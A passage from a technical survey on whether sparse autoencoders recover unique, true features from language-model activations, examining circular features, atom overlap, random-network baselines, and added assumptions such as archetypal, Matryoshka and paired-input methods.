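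An SAE can only approximate a circle by covering it with atoms. Suppose that the activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the offset, and that an SAE has $M$ evenly spaced atoms, one of them active at a time. If the nearest atom is at an angle $\theta$ from the activation, the best coefficient is $\cos\theta$ and the error has length $\sin\theta$. Averaging over the circle gives a squared error of

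$$\frac12 - \frac{M}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{M} .$$

| Atoms on the circle | Average squared error | Cosine similarity of neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 0.98 |

When activations lie on a circle and an SAE uses one latent at a time, the reconstruction error never reaches zero. An SAE with spare latents can always reduce the error by adding atoms, so the data don't determine how many there should be. The data also don't determine the atoms' directions, because rotating all of them together leaves the error unchanged. If the SAE can use two latents at a time, any four atoms spaced at right angles in the circle's plane reproduce the circle exactly, so the activations identify at most the plane.

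Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds would hardly reveal this. Two sets of 16 atoms evenly spaced around a circle can be misaligned by at most about 11 degrees, so each atom in one set has a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

If only seven points on a circle occur, one for each day, an SAE with seven latents and one active at a time reconstructs every point exactly, and no other dictionary of that size does. But a researcher who looked only at its latents would see seven separate features and no circle. A feature that varies over more dimensions needs far more atoms, because halving the distance between neighbouring atoms on a sphere in $d$ dimensions multiplies their number by about $2^{d-1}$.

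Covering curves with atoms would produce what Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. With 16 atoms on the circle, a linear map predicts only about 1% of the error. But this error falls by a factor of about four whenever the number of atoms doubles, whereas the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed constant as SAEs gained latents. Either SAEs use few of their extra latents on curves, or most of the nonlinear error has another source. The known circles are too few to show how common curved features are.

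### Overlap between atoms

The coherence guarantees depend on the two most similar atoms, and real dictionaries contain very similar ones. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by its highest product of encoder similarity and decoder similarity with any other latent. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, so both similarities must exceed 0.9 in absolute value. These pairs point in nearly opposite directions. A mutual coherence of 0.9 guarantees unique codes only for $k < 1.06$, which allows just one active atom.

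Opposite pairs are mostly harmless, since one atom with a signed coefficient could replace both. Atoms that point in nearly the same direction are a bigger problem. The latents for "the" and for possessives that Zhang and Wang describe have a similarity of 0.74, which also limits the guarantee to one active atom. Neighbouring atoms on a finely covered curve would be even more similar.

Averages look better than these extremes. In the SAE that Nelson and colleagues measured, atoms that are active together overlap less than twice as much as random ones. The coherence of the true atoms is unknown. It could be lower than that of the learned atoms, because an SAE that splits a feature or covers a curve with several atoms creates similar atoms that the network may not have.

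### Which features occur together

No real text contains all $3 \times 10^{96}$ supports, so only the theorems that need fewer combinations could apply. Nested concepts violate the conditions of many of these, and rare features are another obstacle. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's theorem, for example, requires every three atoms to occur together repeatedly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in which feature frequencies range from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale to imitate the long tail of rare features in real SAEs. A feature in the middle of this range is active on about one input in 2,200. If such features were independent, two of them would occur together about 100 times in $5 \times 10^8$ tokens, but a given set of three would have only about a 4% chance of occurring together at all.

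The experiment used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and SAEs with the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success means the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other three designs failed in training. When frequencies were unequal, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, and each SAE explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK found 85% of the features in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark had only 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 32 here.

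These features were independent. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, TopK explained 90% of the variance at $k = 20$, but its average best similarity to the true atoms was 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, with a similarity of 0.32. At $k = 100$ the similarities rose to 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

Dorrell's tests on French and computer code showed that the choice of text also affects which combinations of features occur. Training an SAE on clinical text alone lowers its error but makes some features harder to identify. A feature for medical subject matter would be active almost everywhere in such text, so sparsity could hardly separate its direction from those of other features.

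### SAEs on networks with random weights

Despite these failures, SAEs reconstruct most of the variance, and many of their latents have clear meanings. Researchers often take this as evidence that the latents are features of the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the same success occurs when the network has learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

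- the trained model
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent embedding

"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on activations from trained language models, randomised versions of those models, and a control. It scored 100 latents per SAE by how well a language model's description of each latent predicted the tokens on which it fires. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised version's reconstruction measures were also far closer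 to the trained model's than to the control's. In small models, the trained version had a clearer lead.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. If the input is already a sparse sum $Dz$, a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into $WDz$, which has the same codes but different atoms. A unique sparse dictionary could therefore exist for a random network, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network learned. Random layers may also create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a random two-layer network, SAEs could compress the outputs almost as sparsely as those for truly sparse data.

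Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the two sets of latents that the scores did not capture, in how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, whereas latents from the randomised models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. The result shows a weakness in the scores, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

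Earlier experiments had found clearer differences between random and trained networks. Bricken and colleagues could tell random from trained one-layer transformers by their interpretability scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that useful concepts in chess need not be sparse, whereas concepts in language usually are. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted Heap and colleagues' result but attributed part of it to the method of scoring descriptions.

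### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. They tested three baselines: the fixed random decoder described in the previous section, a fixed random encoder, and a soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms can move but must each keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random start. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how well the best one or five latents predict a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

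| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

In tests by Korznikov and colleagues across layers, models and designs, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. They nevertheless conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The gaps are small enough that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right atoms.

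The baselines are also less random than they sound. The random atoms in the table come from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and the explained variance falls to 0.430 if the atoms are evenly distributed instead. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which can learn to detect a concept regardless of the atom it is paired with. A soft-frozen atom can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its initial value and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature. The random encoder is the strictest test of what the latents detect, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

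Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because SAE atoms seemed to move little in training. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most atoms were still close to their random starting directions. If atoms stayed close to those directions, that would help explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree. But if two atoms start in unrelated directions and move towards the same true feature, each keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its start, their similarity to each other ends at only about 0.36. Song and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.80 between SAEs, so the atoms in those SAEs must have moved much further.

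The tests may be too crude to show real differences. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the suite Korznikov and colleagues used for their probing and editing tests. Two of its other measures failed so clearly that Chanin advises against using them, and the rest were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. An SAE's success in these tests is therefore evidence that the activations have a compact and partly readable description, but it is compatible with many different dictionaries.

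### The premises compared

| Premise | Results that need it | Measured in real networks | How badly it fails | Does a noise-tolerant version survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sparse sums | All uniqueness theorems for sparse coding | SAEs leave 11–20% of variance unexplained, and the error depends on the activation | Errors of 0.34–0.44 of the activation's length, against an allowed 0.019 or less | No. The bounds are too tight, and ICA tolerates only independent Gaussian noise |
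| Few active features | Spark limit, L1 recovery, SAE theorems | About 105 latents in one SAE fire on over 10% of tokens | Mildly for codes, badly for features that are almost always active | Partly. Codes can stay unique, but always-active features fix only a subspace |
| One direction per feature | All theorems on sparse codes and linear ICA | Circles in Mistral and Llama | Completely for those features; their share is unknown | At most for the subspace, not for atoms within it |
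| Low overlap | Coherence and restricted isometry guarantees, clustering algorithms | Dense pairs with similarities beyond −0.9; average overlap under twice that of random atoms | The coherence guarantee covers one active atom | Partly. Nelson and colleagues need near-isometry only on likely supports, but also a tiny error |
| Rich combinations | Hillar and Sommer, Garfinkle and Hillar, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | Nested concepts, long tails of rare features, dense latents that occur together | Hopelessly for all supports, and for nested features even in weaker versions | Partly. Peng and colleagues allow missing supports and some error, but their constant is too large for practical SAEs |

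## Extra assumptions that single out one basis

Sparsity alone can leave several dictionaries that fit equally well, as it does with nested features, so choosing one requires an extra assumption. If that assumption is true of the network or the text, the chosen dictionary reflects something real about them, but if the assumption is only a rule for choosing, a different rule would be equally valid.

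### What an added assumption does

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe a model by two parts, a distribution for the codes and a mixing map $g$ that turns codes into activations. Suppose that two permitted models produce activations with exactly the same distribution. If the mixing maps are continuous and never send two codes to the same activation, and the codes cover the whole space of possible codes, some transformation $\tau$ connects the two models:

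$$g(z) = g'(\tau(z)) .$$

This $\tau$ has to turn one permitted mixing map into another and one permitted code distribution into another. Assumptions about the mixing limit which transformations meet the first condition, and assumptions about the codes limit which meet the second. If the only transformations that meet both conditions are harmless, such as reordering and rescaling, the model is identifiable.

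Take two independent sources with variance 1. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above.

| Assumption | Transformations still possible |
|---|---|
| Independent sources with variance 1 | Rotations of Gaussian sources and many nonlinear maps |
| The mixing is linear and invertible | Rotations and reflections |
| At most one source is Gaussian | Swaps and sign changes |

The second assumption excludes the nonlinear maps, including the one Gresele and colleagues describe. The third excludes the rotations that mix the sources, by Comon's theorem.

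Sparse coding restricts the possible codes to those within a sparsity limit $k$. If the mixing is linear with spark above $2k$, and the codes have positive density on every support, then the features are determined up to reordering and rescaling. Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee because nothing in their design enforces the spark condition.

The theorem also allows Gaussian noise, provided that its covariance is the same in every permitted model. Otherwise, the data may not distinguish noise from features. Suppose that an observation is $u$ half of the time and $v$ half of the time. One model has two equally common concepts, one for each observation. In another, concept $a$ occurs three quarters of the time and produces $u$ with probability 2/3 and $v$ otherwise, while concept $b$ always produces $v$. Both models fit the data perfectly. But under the first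 model, observing $v$ determines the concept, while under the second, $a$ and $b$ are then equally likely. Similarly, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be noise or further features.

### Atoms built from data points

Restricting the atoms is one way to shrink the set of permitted mixing maps. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning that it is a weighted average of data points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They can't store a weight for every activation, so they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use weighted averages of the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each atom deviate from its average by a limited amount.

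In the earlier example of two features whose coefficients always stay within a factor of two of each other, no average of the activations points along a true atom. The rule therefore selects the same atoms as the L1 penalty, along the edges of the data. This answer is unique but wrong, so every successful run would return the same wrong atoms. If each feature sometimes occurred alone, the edges would lie along the true atoms.

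The problem is worse for nested features. If Labradors never occur without dogs, the Labrador direction lies outside the hull. The nearest allowed atom is the Labrador direction plus the smallest share of the dog direction that accompanies it. This gives the same absorbed dictionary that an L1 penalty selects.

In practice, the rule may restrict the atoms' directions very little. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations, which puts their average at zero. Zero then lies inside the hull, so the hull contains a vector, though perhaps a very short one, in every direction in which the activations vary.

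They nevertheless measured a large gain in agreement between runs on image models:

| Measure | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (DINOv2, 2,000 atoms) | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Agreement between runs (same SAEs) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Coherence (same SAEs) | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Similarity to classifier directions (ConvNeXt, 32,000 atoms) | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy at detecting objects in collages (DINOv2) | 0.81 | 0.94 |

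Shared starting points may account for some of the agreement between runs. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a different cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with the same atoms. The classical conditions don't explain the improved agreement, because coherence rose and neither dictionary's coherence is low enough to guarantee unique codes for more than one active atom.

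The fourth row is better evidence of discovery. For each image class, Fel and colleagues found the atom most similar to the last-layer weights that detect the class. The network uses these weight directions, and the SAE was trained without them. However, a classifier's weights often line up with the average activation of each class, so the cluster centres alone might score well. In the last row, each image is a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the score is the accuracy of the best latent for each object. With 20 equally common objects, a latent that never fires is right 80% of the time, so the TopK score is unimpressive and the archetypal SAE's gain is substantial.

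Two experiments could test whether archetypal SAEs discover their atoms in the data or get them from the choice of cluster centres. A researcher could start an ordinary TopK SAE at the same centres, and if it matched the archetypal scores, the benefit would come from the starting points. They could also train archetypal SAEs with different sets of centres, and if the resulting SAEs disagreed with each other, the atoms would depend on the choice of centres.

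*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applies a similar geometric view to methods that use human labels. Labelled concepts and SAE atoms each define a cone, the set of all their non-negative combinations, but the methods select the cone differently. Labels select one cone by an explicit convention, and an SAE's cone can then be compared with it.

### Reconstruction at several sizes

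Matryoshka SAEs leave the set of permitted dictionaries unchanged and alter the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$L = \sum_i \big\| x - b - D_{1:m_i}\, z_{1:m_i} \big\|^2 .$$

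They add an auxiliary term and limit the number of active latents as usual.

A small example shows the effect on nested features. The dog and Labrador atoms are perpendicular, with coefficients of 1, and 20% of dogs are Labradors. The SAE has two latents and no offset, and its loss covers both the reconstruction from the first latent alone and the reconstruction from the two together. The table gives the average squared error per dog.

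| Dictionary | First latent alone | Both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| True atoms | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| True atoms, both tilted by 7° | 0.163 | 0.012 | 0.175 |

The absorbed dictionary does badly because its dog latent doesn't activate on Labradors, which leaves the first reconstruction empty. The true dictionary does better, but tilting its dog atom slightly towards Labradors lowers the loss further, because this improves the first reconstruction by more than it harms the second. This effect is called hedging, and more data wouldn't remove it. Chanin and colleagues found it to be worse in Matryoshka SAEs.

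Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial data in 20 dimensions, where the features formed a tree and each child occurred only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with the correct number of latents absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing, and its atoms matched the true ones apart from small overlaps of the kind the calculation predicts. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than the alternatives and were better at detecting and removing specific concepts, but they reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

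No uniqueness theorem supports these results. The nested loss favours whichever features reduce the error most when latents are scarce, and the researcher chooses the nested dictionary sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees the same features across runs or sparsity levels. Training with several sets of sizes would be a useful check, because a parent feature that appears with only one set is probably an artefact of that choice.

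The stronger test is whether the network uses the feature. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. They object that this obscures the fact that the model treats "Lily" as a female name. If the model does treat it that way, removing the female direction from an activation for "Lily" should change the pronouns the model predicts, just as removing the S direction affected spelling in the first-letter experiments.

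### Pairs of inputs that differ in few concepts

A researcher can also collect a different kind of data. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the difference between the activations of two texts. If activations are linear in the features, everything the texts share cancels:

$$\tilde{x} - x = D_V\,(\tilde z - z)_V .$$

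Here $V$ is the set of features that ever change within a pair, and $D_V$ contains their atoms. The method looks for the sparsest codes that reconstruct the differences, and it recovers the atoms in $D_V$ up to order and scale under these conditions:

- The atoms in $D_V$ are linearly independent, so at most $n$ features change.
- For any feature $i$, the pairs in which $i$ stays fixed together include a change in every other feature.
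- Whenever a given set of features changes, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, with no fixed ratio between them.

The first condition turns an overcomplete problem into a complete one, but it also limits where the guarantee applies. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could pair random prompts, but in the running example such pairs would eventually change all 4,096 features, and a 768-dimensional space can contain at most 768 linearly independent atoms.

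Pairs of activations can separate nested features, while single activations cannot, because a text about a Labrador and a text about another dog differ in the child feature (Labrador) but not in the parent (dog). The table compares the true atoms with the absorbed ones.

| What the two texts are about | Active latents, true atoms | Active latents, absorbed atoms |
|---|---|---|
| A Labrador and another dog | 1 | 2 |
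| A Labrador and no dog | 2 | 1 if the coefficients have a fixed ratio, otherwise 2 |
| Another dog and no dog | 1 | 1 |

If the ratio varies, the true atoms are never worse and sometimes better. If the ratio is fixed, the result depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. The training method replaces the count of active latents with an L1 constraint. Under this constraint, with all coefficients equal to 1, absorption is favored once pairs of the second kind are more than 2.4 times as common as pairs of the first kind. Pairing texts at random would exceed this threshold, so the choice of pairs is part of the assumption.

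Joshi and colleagues measured recovery by the correlation between latents and labelled concepts, using the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The largest gain came on artificial pairs with two correlated concepts, where their method scored 0.90, a TopK SAE 0.55 and a supervised linear classifier 0.77. At most one concept changed in each of these pairs, so every difference already pointed along a single atom. The gains were smaller on real data. On prompts about refusing requests, their method scored 0.62 and the best ordinary SAE 0.61, a difference well within the variation between runs.

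They also learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and found that it worked on words for household objects. This is evidence that the network has a general direction, because one tied to the training pairs would be less likely to transfer. But when they used more latents than there were changing concepts, the correlation with the labels fell substantially while steering accuracy rose, so good steering does not prove identifiability.

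Another way to check whether a method discovered its directions is to learn them from two unrelated collections of pairs. Directions that appear in both are less likely to reflect how someone assembled the pairs. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes related theories, including work by Yao and colleagues that derives guarantees from properties that stay the same across several environments.

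### Changing the model to fit the dictionary

The remaining approach fixes the dictionary and then trains the model to use it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) further trained an existing TopK SAE, with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active, using a penalty on the overlap between atoms. They then froze the atoms, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder on mathematical problems.

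Because the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, their input is exactly a sum of 20 atoms and an offset. The premise that failed badly for ordinary activations therefore holds by construction, but for a new model, so it gives little evidence about which features the original model had.

The penalty also does not make the codes provably unique. With 20 active atoms, the coherence guarantee requires every pair of atoms to have a similarity below 1/39, or 0.026. Such a dictionary might exist for Gemma 2 2B, since in 2,304 dimensions the Welch bound on the largest similarity is 0.020 for this many atoms. But random directions would have a largest similarity of about 0.13, and the penalty acts on the sum of squared similarities, which even the best dictionary can reduce only about 4% below the value for random directions.

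Miller and colleagues instead prove a bound on interference, the unintended effect that editing one feature has through the others. The bound is proportional to the sum of an atom's squared similarities with all other atoms, averaged over the atoms. For 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this average is at least 27, so the bound can't approach zero however strong the penalty is.

The experiment replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another in 3,960 variants of mathematical problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, while accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. The evidence on side effects is weaker, because the edited answers shared 77.3% of the original answer's words in order with the strongest penalty, 76.3% with none, and less than 76.3% with the two intermediate penalties.

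Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark made a smaller change in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They fine-tuned only the layers after the SAE, which reduced the loss in prediction quality from inserting the SAE. The SAE still receives the same activations, so the fine-tuning doesn't change how far those activations determine the dictionary.

To measure how much the dictionary in these experiments depends on the original network, a researcher could fine-tune the model around random atoms with equally low overlap. If editing worked just as well, the network would have learned to use an arbitrary dictionary. If it worked worse, the learned atoms must have matched something already in the network. Repeating the successful edits in the original model would test for that match directly.

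### Choosing features by their effect on the output

All of these methods select atoms mainly by how they describe activations. Another proposal is to prefer features with distinct effects on the network's output, which uses information that the activations don't contain.

In the family of dictionaries for dogs and Labradors, the child's atom is $d_c - \lambda d_p$. Suppose adding $d_p$ to an activation raises only the score of the word "bark", and adding $d_c$ raises only the score of "retriever", each by 1. The child's atom then changes the score of "bark" by $-\lambda$ and the score of "retriever" by 1. If we want each atom to affect as few outputs as possible, we must choose $\lambda = 0$, which gives the true dictionary.

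The rule can also produce a tie. Suppose that $d_p$ raises both scores by 1. The child's atom now changes them by $-\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, so it affects only one output both at $\lambda = 0$ and at $\lambda = 1$. Sparse effects, like sparse codes, therefore need their own conditions to guarantee a unique basis.

Liu's theorem on querying a function comes closest to a guarantee, but nobody has shown that the later layers of a language model have the form it assumes.

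The experimental evidence mostly supports using effects to check features that another method has found, as in the first-letter experiments. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) bears on whether sparse dictionaries are a good starting point. It cites evidence that supervised methods often outperform them in applications such as steering, and its title names individual neurons as an alternative basis.

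Even when selecting features by their effects works, the result depends on which effects the researcher measures. If the researcher tests only mathematical problems, a feature for French grammar might have no effect and would be dropped from the dictionary. Testing the selected features on other kinds of text would show whether they describe the network in general or only its behavior on the original task.
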